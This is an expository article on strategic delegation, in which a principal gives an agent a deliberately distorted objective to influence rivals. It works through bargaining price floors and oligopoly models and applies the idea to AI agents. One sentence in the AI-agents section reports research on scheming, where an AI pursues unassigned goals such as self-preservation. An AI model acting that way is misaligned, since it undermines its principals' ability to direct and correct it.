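# Strategic delegation and the incentive to give AI agents distorted objectives

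## What strategic delegation is and when it can work

Strategic delegation is choosing an agent, or the goal an agent pursues, to influence how other people behave. The principal is the person, firm or state that sends the agent. The agent, or delegate, may be a manager, a lawyer, an ambassador or a piece of software. Most people delegate because they lack time or skill, and they want an agent who will do roughly what they would have done themselves. A principal who delegates strategically gains from having an agent who acts differently than the principal would.

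Suppose an owner wants to sell a car that is worth nothing to her, and a buyer would pay up to $10,000 for it. If she bargains for herself and the two are equally good at it, they settle near $5,000, halfway between those values. If she instead hires a salesman who every buyer knows will never go below the list price of $6,000, only the $4,000 between that price and the buyer's limit is left to bargain over. If the buyer and the salesman split that evenly, the buyer pays $8,000.

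Cai and Cont (2001), in *Agency Problems and Commitment in Delegated Bargaining*, derived the general formula from a standard model in which two sides take turns making offers. If the buyer's valuation is s, the price floor is z, and the salesman can win a share r of the disputed amount, the price is z + r(s − z). Without a floor the price would be rs, so the floor raises it by (1 − r)z, which is $3,000 in the car sale.

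The floor also loses the owner some sales. A buyer who would pay at most $5,500 walks away, although the owner would have accepted half that. In Cai and Cont's worked example, the buyer's valuation is equally likely to be anywhere from 10 to 950, and the seller must set the floor before knowing it. Her best floor is between 365 and 390, and about 39% of negotiations then fail. Her average gain is still more than 65% higher than without a floor (281 against 170). The buyer's average gain falls from 256 to 115, and about 16% of the possible gains from trade are lost.

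The owner could announce the same floor herself, but nobody would have much reason to believe her, because everyone can see that when the $5,500 buyer appears, she would rather take $2,750 than nothing. The salesman can credibly refuse if his contract gives him a reason to. In Cai and Cont's version, he earns a commission on whatever he gets above the floor and must pay money back if he sells below it, so he prefers no sale to one below the floor.

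### Schelling on agents

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that haggling has no logical stopping point. There is usually a range of prices that both sides prefer to no deal. Each would give way rather than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so neither has a convincing last offer. Schelling wrote that in bargaining "weakness is often strength", because the side that does well is very often the one that can no longer give way.

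Schelling's main example is a man who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. Claiming that $16,000 is his limit achieves little, because the seller knows it is not. But he could make it his limit by signing an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than the house is worth to him. An agent can also create a real limit. Suppose the buyer is acting for a board of directors that has authorised at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows this, they can only take the offer or leave it.

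Schelling describes two ways that agents help. A principal can give an agent instructions that are hard to change and that the other side can see, as the board does. Or the principal can bring in someone who has stakes of their own. A driver who threatens to sue over a dented car is not very frightening, since most people would rather settle than go to court. An insurance company that makes the same threat will sue, because it has to protect its reputation for later accidents. Schelling also gives the example of extortionists, who use thugs and sadists to collect because a victim believes a threat from someone who would not mind carrying it out. Similarly, a firm that passes its debts to a collecting agency no longer has to hear the debtors' pleas.

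### The two-stage game

Economists later modeled this argument as a two-stage game. In the delegation stage, each principal chooses an objective for an agent. In the play stage, each agent acts to pursue its objective.

Let V₁ and V₂ be the principals' true payoffs, which depend on what both agents do, and let U₁ and U₂ be the objectives the principals give their agents. Agent 1 picks its best reply, the action that maximizes U₁ given what agent 2 does, and agent 2 does the same with U₂. A pair of actions is an equilibrium when each is a best reply to the other. The principals then receive V₁ and V₂, whatever the values of U₁ and U₂.

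An agent is faithful if its objective is its principal's true payoff, whatever the scale. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) note in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* that two payoff functions represent the same preferences exactly when one is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. A salesman who gets a flat 5% of the sale price is therefore faithful in the haggling, and Cai and Cont found that such a contract leaves the price where it would have been without him. A salesman who gets 5% of the amount above $6,000, and owes money below it, ranks the outcomes differently from the owner. He has a distorted objective, which is one that a principal deliberately gives an agent even though it differs from the principal's true payoff.

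Strategic delegation benefits the principal when some distorted objective leads to an equilibrium with a higher V₁ than a faithful agent would produce, after subtracting the cost of hiring. A small game of Schelling's shows how. A rival first chooses Left or Right, and the principal's side then chooses Up or Down.

| Rival's move | Reply | Rival gets | Principal gets | Agent gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
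| Left | Up | 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Left | Down | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Up | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Right | Down | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose first that the principal plays in person. The best reply to Left is Up (5 against 0), and the best reply to Right is Down (1 against 0). The rival can predict these replies, so it expects 3 from Left and 5 from Right. It therefore chooses Right, and the principal gets 1.

Now the principal delegates the move to an agent with the payoffs in the last column. The agent does better with Up whatever the rival does (2 against 1 after Left, 1 against 0 after Right), whereas the principal would have given in after Right. Facing this agent, the rival gets 3 from Left and only 2 from Right, so it chooses Left and the principal collects 5. Even if the principal has to pay the agent's 2 out of that, the remaining 3 is three times what the principal could get alone.

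Delegating the move is a commitment, meaning a restriction on one's own later behaviour that others can see and that is hard to undo. In this game the agent never has to do what the principal would regret, because the rival changes its behaviour just by expecting it.

### When a distorted objective can pay

In Schelling's game, the principal gains only because the rival switches from Right to Left. So a distorted objective can help only if the other side responds to it. If the rival would do the same thing regardless, no distorted agent could beat a faithful one, because a faithful agent already picks whatever gives the principal most against that behaviour. Sourbut and colleagues give an example of this, devised for another purpose, in which two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 and the beach road 2, less 3 if both cars take the motorway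 and less 2 if both take the beach road. Suppose these are also the passengers' true payoffs. Each car then does better on the motorway whatever the other does (3 against 2, or 6 against 0), and both passengers end up with 3. A passenger who gives her car some other objective cannot make the other car leave the motorway. She can only move her own car to the beach road and get 2.

A rival may also be unable to respond because it has made a binding commitment of its own. If the car buyer's agent may not pay more than $5,000 and the salesman may not accept less than $6,000, there is no sale, even though the car is worth $10,000 to the buyer. Schelling saw this risk of stalemate in all such tactics.

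The other side must also be able to learn the agent's objective, a condition economists call observability. Suppose the rival in the table wrongly believes the agent is faithful. The rival plays Right because it expects Down, but the agent plays Up. The principal gets 0 and still owes the agent 1, which is worse than having no agent. The principal cannot fix this by telling the rival that the agent is stubborn, because a principal with a faithful agent would say the same. Cai and Cont point out that if the buyer cannot see a salesman's contract, the salesman will be tempted to claim a floor just below whatever the buyer can pay, and that this temptation may destroy the credibility of real floors.

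Theorists disagree about how strict this condition is. Koçkesen and Ok (2002), in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*, report Michael Katz's 1991 proof that if the other side cannot see the contracts, a game has the same Nash equilibrium outcomes with delegation as without it. (In a Nash equilibrium, each choice is a best reply to the others.) Koçkesen and Ok reply that a rival can often see that the principal has hired an agent, and may reasonably infer that the principal had a reason to pay for one.

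Strategic delegation also requires the other side to expect the objective to stay in force. Once the rival has gone Right, the principal would like to overrule the agent and play Down, for 1 instead of 0. A rival who expects this will go Right. Such later changes to an agent's instructions are called renegotiation, and the car owner faces the same difficulty. When the $5,500 buyer is about to leave, she and the salesman would both gain by lowering the floor, and if they would do it for him, they would probably do it for others. Schelling's house buyer has a similar problem, because the seller can offer the third party who holds the bet a modest sum to call it off.

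Cai and Cont suggest that reputation can sustain a price floor when a seller has many cars to sell and later buyers hear what earlier ones paid. They also interpret the dealer's invoice price at American car dealerships as a price floor that manufacturers help maintain. Most salesmen there earn a commission on the amount by which the sale price exceeds the invoice price. But the dealer's true cost is lower than the invoice, because manufacturers pay back part of it, usually 2 to 3%, when a car sells, and occasionally add other rebates. A salesman therefore has no incentive to sell below invoice, even when the dealer would profit from it.

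### The ordinary agency problem

A principal who delegates strategically deliberately gives the agent aims that differ from the principal's own. In the ordinary principal-agent problem, on which economists have a large literature, the agent departs from the principal's wishes. The agent may take actions the principal cannot see, such as slacking (moral hazard), or may know something the principal does not, such as how much the agent dislikes hard work (adverse selection). The usual remedies, like pay that depends on results, are meant to bring the agent's aims closer to the principal's. Fershtman and Judd studied rival firms run by hired managers in *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987) and concluded that owners will in general distort their managers' aims when the managers compete with one another.

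A disloyal agent hides its aims from its own principal, whereas in strategic delegation the principal chooses the agent's distorted objective and gains little from it unless the other side knows about it too.

A seller can face both problems at once if a salesman with a price floor is also lazy. In Cai and Cont's model, when effort makes the salesman a better bargainer, the seller should give a more able salesman a lower floor and a higher commission. He can get a good price through his own work, so the seller has less reason to risk losing the sale with a high floor.

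Much recent work on AI agents is about the ordinary principal-agent problem. Kolt (2026) uses the law of agency to analyse AI agents' superior information, discretion and loyalty. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) tests how faithfully AI agents bargain for their users. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) discusses scheming, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody explicitly gave it, such as self-preservation. Sourbut and colleagues come closer to strategic delegation because they study several principals whose agents meet. They measure how far each agent's preferences are from its principal's, but do not study how principals respond to each other's choice of agent. Their measure does not distinguish an agent whose principal chose a distorted objective for it from one that went wrong in training.

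They also prove that even perfectly faithful and competent agents can leave their principals with a total far below the best they could have reached together. A distorted objective might therefore do better, but the proof does not show that one will.

An AI agent is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its principal wants, but this term is hard to apply to strategic delegation. If the car's owner tells her agent to hold out for $6,000 and it refuses $5,500, it is following her instructions. Before the buyer arrives, she wants it to refuse that offer, but after he has left, she may wish it had accepted.

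Strategic delegation matters for AI agents now because people write the agents' objectives down, can change them very easily and can give the same ones to thousands of copies. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) lists speed, replicability and low cost as key differences from human workers. The same features make it harder for the other side to learn an agent's objective and to trust that it will last. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) notes that the system prompts that shape an agent's output are generally hidden. Promises from agents that somebody can start and stop at will may also be no more than what *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) calls "cheap talk".

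## Quantity competition and managers paid for sales

In Schelling's game, the principal gained by handing one decision to an agent with different preferences. In the 1980s economists applied the idea to large companies, which shareholders own and hired managers run. Managers often seem to pursue sales at the expense of profit, and earlier writers had attributed this to the managers' own interests. In *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, Vickers (1985) argued that pursuing sales could also benefit the owners, because firms that aim for maximum profit do not necessarily earn it when they affect one another.

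Vickers's first example works like Schelling's game. Firm B has a monopoly, and firm A profits from entering the market only if B does not fight. Once A has entered, B would earn more by not fighting. But if A knows that B's managers would rather fight than lose customers, it stays out, and B keeps its monopoly.

Fershtman and Judd (1987) and Sklivas, in *The Strategic Choice of Managerial Incentives* (1987), developed similar models of firms that are already in the market. The owners first announce how they will pay their managers. The managers then each choose a quantity to produce, and the price settles at the level that sells the combined output, as in Cournot competition. Sklivas found that the owners' choice of incentives moves these firms towards perfect competition, but moves firms that set prices towards collusion.

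### A reward for revenue works like a lower cost

Suppose a firm makes q units at a cost of c each and sells them at a price P. Its revenue is Pq and its profit is (P − c)q. Fershtman and Judd's owners reward a manager on a mix of the two, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue:

α(P − c)q + (1 − α)Pq = (P − αc)q

The right-hand side is the profit of a firm whose unit cost is αc. A manager whose reward is 80% profit and 20% revenue therefore behaves exactly like one who cares only about profit but believes each unit costs 80% of its true cost.

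Vickers's contract instead pays the manager profit plus a bonus of θ for every unit sold. This equals (P − c)q + θq = (P − (c − θ))q, so the manager acts as if the unit cost were c − θ, as Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2011) point out in *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages*. If the owner knows c, a bonus of (1 − α)c has the same effect as a weight of 1 − α on revenue. Either contract can be summarized by one number, x, the unit cost on which the manager acts.

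### Two firms that each gain by distorting

*How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) gives a simple numerical example in which users tell software agents their production costs. The price is 1 minus the two firms' total output, and each firm's true cost is 1/2 per unit.

If the rival makes r units, a manager who acts on cost x chooses q to maximize q(1 − q − r − x). The best reply is q = (1 − x − r)/2, so each extra unit from the rival makes the manager cut output by half a unit. Such choices are called strategic substitutes: when one side becomes more aggressive, the other's best reply is to back off. If both managers play their best replies, the outputs and price are:

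q₁ = (1 + x₂ − 2x₁)/3

q₂ = (1 + x₁ − 2x₂)/3

P = (1 + x₁ + x₂)/3

With honest objectives, x₁ and x₂ are both 1/2. Each firm produces 1/6, the price is 2/3, and each owner earns (2/3 − 1/2) × 1/6 = 1/36.

Suppose only the first owner distorts its manager's objective. With x₂ at 1/2, the formulas give the first firm an output of 1/2 − 2x₁/3 and a price of 1/2 + x₁/3. Its true profit is (x₁/3)(1/2 − 2x₁/3), which is highest when x₁ = 3/8, or a reward of 75% profit and 25% revenue. The first firm then produces 1/4 and the second 1/8, and the price is 5/8. The first owner earns 1/32, up from 1/36, and the rival earns 1/64.

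The first owner gains only because the rival cuts its output from 1/6 to 1/8. Had the rival stayed at 1/6, the first owner would have earned only 1/48 from an output of 1/4. Even after the rival's cut, an output of 1/4 is more than the owner's best reply to 1/8, which is 3/16, so the owner is tempted to overrule the manager, as the principal was in Schelling's game.

Lambertini's *Delegation and Cartel Stability* compares the lone delegating firm to a Stackelberg leader, which chooses its output first and leaves the other firm to adjust. The two managers actually choose at the same time, but the contract has the same effect as moving first because the rival can see it and knows how much the delegating firm's manager will want to produce.

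The second owner can do the same. Given x₂, the first owner's best choice is x₁ = (2 − x₂)/4, and given x₁, the second owner's is x₂ = (2 − x₁)/4. Both conditions hold only when both managers act on a cost of 2/5, which means a reward of 80% profit and 20% revenue. Each firm then makes 1/5, the price is 3/5, and each owner earns 1/50. Each owner distorts a little less than if only one owner did so, because a firm facing an aggressive rival sells fewer units (1/5 instead of 1/4) and so gains less from the higher price when the rival cuts back.

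The table compares honest objectives with the equilibrium distortion. Profits are in units of 1/900 so that they are whole numbers, and the first firm's profit is listed first.

| | Second firm honest (1/2) | Second firm distorted (2/5) |
|---|---|---|
| First firm honest (1/2) | 25, 25 | 16, 28 |
| First firm distorted (2/5) | 28, 16 | 18, 18 |

Each owner earns more by distorting, whatever the other does. An owner who distorts earns 28 instead of 25 if the other does not, and 18 instead of 16 if the other does. But when both distort, each earns 18, which is 28% less than the 25 each would earn if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side has a choice that is better for it whatever the other does, but both end up worse off when both make that choice.

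According to Fanti, Gori and Sodini, in *Managerial delegation theory revisited*, other economists have found the same dilemma when the manager's reward depends on market share or the rival's profit instead of sales. In all of these models, the owner sets the contract alone. Fanti and colleagues assume instead that managers bargain over how much weight their bonus gets, and find that owners may then prefer not to delegate.

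### What buyers gain

Although the owners lose, buyers gain because they get more goods at a lower price. Economists measure buyers' benefit as consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay for each unit and what they do pay. In this market it equals half the square of total output. Total surplus is consumer surplus plus both firms' profits. The table again gives all surpluses and profits in units of 1/900.

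| | Both honest | One distorts (3/8) | Both distort (2/5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 1/3 | 3/8 | 2/5 |
| Price | 2/3 | 5/8 | 3/5 |
| Combined profit | 50 | 42.2 | 36 |
| Consumer surplus | 50 | 63.3 | 72 |
| Total surplus | 100 | 105.5 | 108 |

When both owners distort their managers' objectives, the owners together lose 14 and buyers gain 22. Total surplus rises from 100 to 108 in the table's units (1/9 to 3/25). The maximum is 112.5 (1/8), which would require a price equal to the true cost of 1/2. Distortion therefore removes nearly two thirds of the surplus loss that occurs under honest competition. Scrimitore (2010), in *Managerial Incentives and Stackelberg Equilibria in Oligopoly*, finds more generally that total surplus rises with the number of delegating firms when firms compete in quantities.

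Distorted objectives therefore make outcomes worse for the two principals here but better for everyone taken together. Two honest firms produce too little for buyers, because each holds back output to keep the price up. Distorted managers hold back less, which partly corrects the problem. If both managers acted on a cost below 1/4, however, the price would fall below the true cost and total surplus would start to shrink. The benefit goes to people outside the contest, so without such people, nothing would offset the principals' loss.

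Buyers may not gain from sales bonuses if the firms compete repeatedly. Two firms can sustain a cartel if each expects cheating to bring ordinary competition from then on and values future profit enough. Lambertini calculates that, without delegation, each must value the next period's profit at 9/17 or more of the same profit today. His formula gives a threshold of only 1/9 if both use the equilibrium sales bonus.

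Part of that drop comes from his assumption that the sales-minded manager also chooses how much to produce when cheating, and so produces more than the most profitable amount. But even if a cheating owner could choose the most profitable output, the threshold would still fall to about 0.26, because competition between managers with distorted objectives is a harsher punishment. In the example, a cartel would charge 3/4, and buyers would be worse off than with two honest competitors.

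*Strategic delegation in cournot oligopoly with incomplete information* (Merzoni, 2000) describes another exception. In this model, delegation lowers the industry's output in every state of the world, at least when demand is linear. Expected output rises only because favourable states become more likely, and consumers may not benefit.

### Unequal and uncertain costs

Both owners in the example lose because their firms are equally efficient. Kolumbus and Nisan prove that if both firms still produce something after distorting, neither earns more than it would have with honest reports. But a firm with much lower costs can sometimes push the other out of the market and earn more by distorting.

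Suppose the first firm's unit cost is still 1/2 but the second's is 7/10. If both managers act on true costs, the first firm produces 7/30 and the second only 1/30, at a price of about 0.73. If the first owner has the manager act on a cost of 2/5 instead, the first firm produces 3/10 and the price falls to 0.70. The second firm can no longer sell at a profit, so it stops producing. The first owner's profit rises from about 0.054 to 0.060, and buyers still pay less even though only one firm is left.

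Kolumbus and Nisan also show that honest reports are an equilibrium in only two cases. One is when a firm would produce nothing anyway, so there is no rival to influence. The other is when both firms have zero costs, because their software agents do not accept a cost below zero. A reward for revenue has the same limitation, since any fraction of a zero cost is still zero, but a bonus per unit would still encourage higher output.

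Owners often have to set pay before they know what production will cost. Fershtman and Judd find that this uncertainty reduces the distortion, but by less if the two firms' costs tend to move together. In the example, suppose each firm's unit cost is equally likely to be 2/5 or 3/5, and the managers learn both costs after the owners fix the contracts but before choosing output. If the costs are independent, the equilibrium weight on profit rises from 80% to about 82.2%. If they are always equal, it rises only to about 81.5%.

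A manager paid partly for revenue acts as if every cost were lower by the same percentage, which also narrows the gap between a high cost and a low one. The manager therefore responds too little to changes in cost and produces too much when cost is high. This mistake loses more profit when cost is more uncertain, so owners then put more weight on profit. If the rival's cost is high at the same time, the rival produces less and the price is higher, so the excess units reduce profit by less.

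Vickers's bonus avoids this because it reduces every cost by the same amount, which leaves the difference unchanged. In the example, the best bonus remains 1/10 per unit however uncertain the costs are. The two contracts are therefore equivalent only when owners know the costs, and Fershtman and Judd's result on uncertainty depends partly on the kind of contract.

### More than two firms

Lekeas and Stamatopoulos give formulas for any number of identical firms, n. Let a be the price at which buyers would stop buying, which is 1 in the example. If all the owners delegate and the managers choose at the same time, the equilibrium bonus per unit is (a − c)(n − 1)/(n² + 1). The bonus is the same for two firms as for three, and then falls towards zero. With a true cost of 1/2, the formulas give these results:

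| Firms | Cost the managers act on | Price, all honest | Price, all distorted | Profit each owner loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.400 | 0.667 | 0.600 | 28% |
| 3 | 0.400 | 0.625 | 0.550 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.423 | 0.583 | 0.519 | 73% |
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.545 | 0.505 | 88% |

As the number of firms grows, the distortion shrinks but destroys a larger share of profit. Ten firms whose managers maximize profit already sell at only about 0.045 above cost, so even a small bonus for sales eliminates most of the margin. The formulas also imply that n firms with managers paid for sales produce as much in total as n² firms with profit-maximizing managers, so two produce as much as four and ten as much as a hundred.

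This assumes that all the firms sell the same product. Scrimitore finds that owners distort their managers' objectives less as the firms' products become less alike, and not at all when the products are unrelated. One firm's output then has no effect on the other's price, so an aggressive manager cannot make the rival cut its output.

The order in which managers choose their outputs also matters. Lekeas and Stamatopoulos study a market where owners announce all the contracts at the start, and managers then choose their outputs one after another. The owner whose manager goes first offers no bonus. Owners whose managers go later offer progressively larger bonuses and earn more.

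With two firms and the example's numbers, the second manager acts as if the unit cost were 1/3. The first manager anticipates this and produces only 1/6, while the second produces 1/4. The second owner earns 1/48 and the first earns 1/72. If neither owner had distorted their manager's objective, the first mover would have earned 1/32 and the other firm 1/64, so the contract makes moving first a disadvantage.

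## Price competition and which way to distort

In the quantity example, each owner gained from an aggressive manager because the rival produced less. Many firms instead set prices for products that are similar but not identical, such as two brands of running shoe. If one brand cuts its price, the other usually does best to cut its own, so aggression makes the market worse for the firm that starts it.

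Fershtman and Judd found that when firms compete on price, owners credit managers with less than the true profit on an extra sale. This fits Sklivas's finding that delegation moves price-setting firms towards collusion.

### Two firms that each raise their price

Suppose two firms have no production costs, and what the first firm sells depends on both prices:

q₁ = 1 − p₁ + p₂/2

The second firm's demand has the same form. Each owner can again have the manager act on a false unit cost, x. The first manager then chooses p₁ to maximize (p₁ − x₁)q₁, and the best reply is p₁ = (1 + x₁)/2 + p₂/4. If the rival raises its price by 4 cents, the manager raises the firm's own by 1 cent. Such choices are called strategic complements: when one side becomes more aggressive, the other's best reply is to follow, and the same holds when one side becomes softer. If both managers play their best replies, the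 first firm's price and sales are:

p₁ = (10 + 8x₁ + 2x₂)/15

q₁ = (10 − 7x₁ + 2x₂)/15

With honest managers, both false costs are zero. Each firm charges 2/3, sells 2/3 and earns 4/9, or about 0.444.

If only the first owner distorts, the best false cost is 5/56, or about 0.09. The first firm's price rises to 0.714, and the rival's rises from 0.667 to 0.679. The first owner's profit increases from 0.4444 to 0.4464. If the rival had not raised its price, the first owner's profit would have fallen to 0.4422.

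If both owners distort, the first owner's best choice is x₁ = (5 + x₂)/56, and the second owner's has the same form. Both conditions hold only when each manager acts on a cost of 1/11. Prices then rise to 8/11 (0.727), each firm sells 7/11, and each owner earns 56/121 (0.463). The table lists the first firm's profit first.

| | Second firm honest (0) | Second firm distorted (1/11) |
|---|---|---|
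| First firm honest (0) | 0.4444, 0.4444 | 0.4608, 0.4464 |
| First firm distorted (1/11) | 0.4464, 0.4608 | 0.4628, 0.4628 |

As with quantity competition, each owner earns more by distorting, whatever the other does. But with price competition, both end up better off than if neither had distorted. If only one owner distorts, the other gains about eight times as much as the one that distorts, because it benefits from its rival's higher price without overpricing its own product.

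If only one owner distorts its agent's objective, that owner earns less than half a percent more, compared with 12.5% in the quantity example, so even a modest fee for the agent could cancel the benefit. When both owners distort, they get about a third of the extra profit they could make as a cartel, which would charge a price of 1 and earn each owner 1/2.

Consumer surplus falls by 0.079, from 0.889 to 0.810, while the owners' combined profit rises by only 0.037. Distorted objectives therefore reduce total surplus here, whereas they raised it in the quantity example.

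An owner can create a false cost of 1/11 by charging the manager that amount for each unit sold, the reverse of Vickers's sales bonus. If production has a cost, the owner can also use Fershtman and Judd's contract with a weight above 100% on profit and a negative weight on revenue. A manufacturer can similarly inflate an independent shop's cost by charging a wholesale price above its own cost and taking back the shop's profit through a fixed fee.

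### Prices, quantities and the rival's response

*Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1983) defines firms' actions as strategic complements if one firm's aggression raises its rival's gain from being slightly more aggressive, and as strategic substitutes if it lowers that gain.

Price competition often produces complements and quantity competition often produces substitutes, but Bulow and colleagues point out that the reverse can also happen. For example, quantities can be complements when demand has constant elasticity, meaning that a 1% price increase always reduces sales by the same percentage. With two equal firms, quantities are complements if that percentage is between 0.5 and 1. Each firm then responds to its rival's higher output by producing more, so an owner would want a manager who holds output back.

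### Why a small distortion pays

Let y₁ and y₂ be the two agents' actions, such as prices or quantities, and let t be the size of the first agent's distortion. A small increase in t changes the first principal's true payoff V₁ at the rate:

dV₁/dt = (∂V₁/∂y₁)(dy₁/dt) + (∂V₁/∂y₂)(dy₂/dt)

Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007), in *What to maximize if you must*, call the first term the direct effect, which comes from the change in the agent's own behaviour, and the second the indirect effect, which comes from the rival's response. If the agent starts out faithful, the direct effect is zero, because the agent has already chosen the action with the highest payoff for the principal, and a small move away from a smooth maximum barely changes the payoff. The indirect effect need not be zero, because the rival was not choosing what was best for the principal.

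In the price example, suppose only the first manager acts on a false cost, of 0.01. The firm then prices about 0.005 too high, which lowers the owner's profit by roughly 0.00003. The rival raises its price by about 0.0013, which adds around 0.00045 to the owner's profit. If the false cost is ten times larger, the loss becomes 100 times larger but the gain only about 11 times larger. The owner's profit is highest at a false cost of 0.09, and above 0.18 the owner would do better with an honest manager.

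For small distortions, only the indirect effect through the rival's response matters. The profitable direction depends on whether the principal gains or loses when the rival raises its action, and on whether the rival raises or lowers its action when the principal's agent raises its own.

| | Rival follows (complements) | Rival moves the opposite way (substitutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's higher action helps the principal | Aim higher: prices in the example above | Aim lower: paying towards a shared flood wall |
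| Rival's higher action hurts the principal | Aim lower: quantities with the constant-elasticity demand above | Aim higher: quantities in the earlier example |

In the flood wall case, two neighbours each choose how much to pay. Each benefits from the other's payment and pays less when the other pays more. A neighbour therefore gains by sending an agent who seems not to care much about floods.

In *The dynamic evolution of preferences*, Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel (2007) proved that the same rule gives the direction of the distortion when both sides distort. Their proof covers symmetric games with a single equilibrium, in which neither side responds too strongly to the other. They worked out a case in which the first player's true payoff is y₁(a − by₂ − y₁), where b is between −1 and 1, and each player may misjudge the value of a. In equilibrium, both players overestimate it by:

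b²a/(4 + 2b − b²)

The price example has this form, with a = 1 and b = −1/2, and the formula gives 1/11. The quantity example has a = 1/2 and b = 1, which is just outside the allowed range, but the formula still correctly gives 1/10, the amount by which the managers in that example understate their costs.

Since b is squared, a manager's optimism about demand raises the owner's profit whether firms compete on quantity or on price. An optimistic manager produces more when choosing quantities and charges more when choosing prices. Eagerness to sell raises the owner's profit only when firms compete on quantity. An owner therefore needs to know which kind of market the firm is in before rewarding sales volume, but may not need to know this before hiring an optimist.

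### The theorem for almost every game

Heifetz and colleagues were studying evolution. If a distorted objective earns a firm more true profit, competition should favour firms that have one. This challenges the argument by economists such as Milton Friedman that competition drives out firms that do not maximize profit, which would justify assuming that the survivors do.

Heifetz and colleagues' theorem is about families of distortions. A family is one kind of bias that can vary in degree, where a degree of zero means the player pursues its true payoff. For example, a player might put positive weight on the other player's payoff, which makes it altruistic, or negative weight, which makes it spiteful. They prove that, in almost every game and for almost every such family, some nonzero degree gives a player a higher true payoff than zero does, if the other player is undistorted. If more successful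 types spread through a population, the population will therefore not converge on players who maximize their true payoffs.

They apply the theorem directly to delegation. An agent's preferences can serve as the distortion, so in almost every strategic interaction a player would gain by hiring some agent whose preferences differ from the player's own.

"Almost every" here means, roughly, that a game and a family of distortions drawn at random would have zero probability of being an exception. An exception requires an exact coincidence, such as a rival whose best reply does not change at all. But real games are not random draws, and some may be exceptions by design. The theorem also does not establish how large the gain is, so an agent's fee could easily exceed it, or imply that both players gain when both distort.

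The proof requires actions that vary continuously, like prices or effort, and payoffs that change smoothly with them. It also requires an equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither player randomizes, and neither player's action can be at the limit of what is possible. When each side has only two actions, a distorted objective may be useless, as it was for the passengers in the self-driving cars, or very profitable, as in Schelling's game. Heifetz and colleagues acknowledge that such games need a separate analysis.

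Equilibria must also be isolated from one another. Games that repeat forever usually have a continuum of equilibria, and the effect of a distortion can then depend on which one the players choose.

The theorem also assumes that players can observe each other's preferences. Heifetz and colleagues relax this assumption in a single example, which uses the payoff y₁(a − by₂ − y₁) from above. Each player sees the other's degree of optimism plus a random error of limited size, and plays a best reply given what it infers. Undistorted players still do not take over the population. In a working paper, they found that the population converges on the same degree of optimism as without the error, as long as the initial biases lie within a large enough bounded range. They could not prove a general version because games with this kind of uncertainty typically have many equilibria, and they chose an example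 that has only one. Other theorists have found that maximizing the true payoff is stable if preferences are completely hidden.

### Rewarding managers for the rival's profit

A false cost raises or lowers a manager's price by a fixed amount, whatever the rival does. An owner can also change how strongly the manager responds to the rival. Miller and Pazgal (2001), in *The equivalence of price and quantity competition with delegation*, study owners who pay each manager based on the firm's own profit plus a weight, θ, times the rival's profit.

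One of their examples uses the same demand and zero costs as the price example. When managers set prices, each owner chooses θ = 1/3. A manager who cares about the rival's profit is more reluctant to take its customers, and raises the price by 1 cent for every 3 cents the rival adds, instead of every 4. When managers set quantities, each owner chooses θ = −1/5, and the manager gains from hurting the rival. In both cases the firms charge 3/4 and sell 5/8, and each owner earns 15/32 (0.469).

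With the same demand and costs, the three kinds of objective lead to the following prices. The false costs are the ones the owners choose in equilibrium.

| Agent's objective | Price if agents set prices | Price if agents set quantities |
|---|---|---|
| Own true profit | 0.667 | 0.800 |
| Own profit with a false cost | 0.727 | 0.737 |
| Own profit plus θ times the rival's | 0.750 | 0.750 |

With faithful agents, prices are lower when firms set prices than when they set quantities. A firm that expects its rival's price to stay the same can win many customers by undercutting it. If it expects the rival to keep selling the same quantity, it expects the rival's price to fall too, so it gains less from a price cut. Giving the agents false costs removes most of this difference, and having them put weight on the rival's profit removes all of it.

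Miller and Pazgal explain that each owner in effect chooses a point on the rival manager's response curve, which shows how that manager reacts to every move. If owners can induce the same curves whether managers set prices or quantities, they face the same options and make the same choice. The equilibrium would also be the same if one firm set prices and the other set quantities. Contracts based on sales do not give this result because they act like a false cost, which shifts the curve but cannot change its slope.

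But the outcome is harder to predict when owners have more control over their managers. Miller and Pazgal show that if owners can set both the slope and the height of a straight response curve, for instance by putting separate weights on their own revenue and the rival's, any positive prices and quantities consistent with demand can be an equilibrium. Some of these outcomes require implausible contracts, such as one that makes a manager sell less as the price rises. Still, the figure of 3/4 depends on owners having only one number to choose.

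Delbono and Lambertini (2020), in *On the collusive nature of managerial contracts based on comparative performance*, stress that these contracts can raise prices as a cartel would, without any agreement between the firms. In the example, two firms with faithful managers could sustain a price of 3/4 by tacit collusion only if they valued next period's profit at about 14% or more of the same profit today. Owners who reward managers for the rival's profit get the same price even if they do not care about the future. Delbono and Lambertini also find that such contracts keep profits above zero even when the two products are identical, whereas contracts based on sales do not under price competition.

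### Biased estimates and slow learning

Firms that set prices with software can soften competition without giving the software a false cost. *Naive analytics* (Berman and Heller, 2025) models firms whose software estimates, possibly with a bias, how strongly buyers respond to prices and advertising. In equilibrium, each firm's bias is a best reply to the other's. The software underestimates how many customers a higher price would drive away, so prices are too high. It also overestimates the effect of advertising, so firms spend too much on it. An earlier version, *Naive analytics equilibrium* (2020), reports that these biases raise profits when the firms' choices are strategic complements and lower profits when the choices are strategic substitutes.

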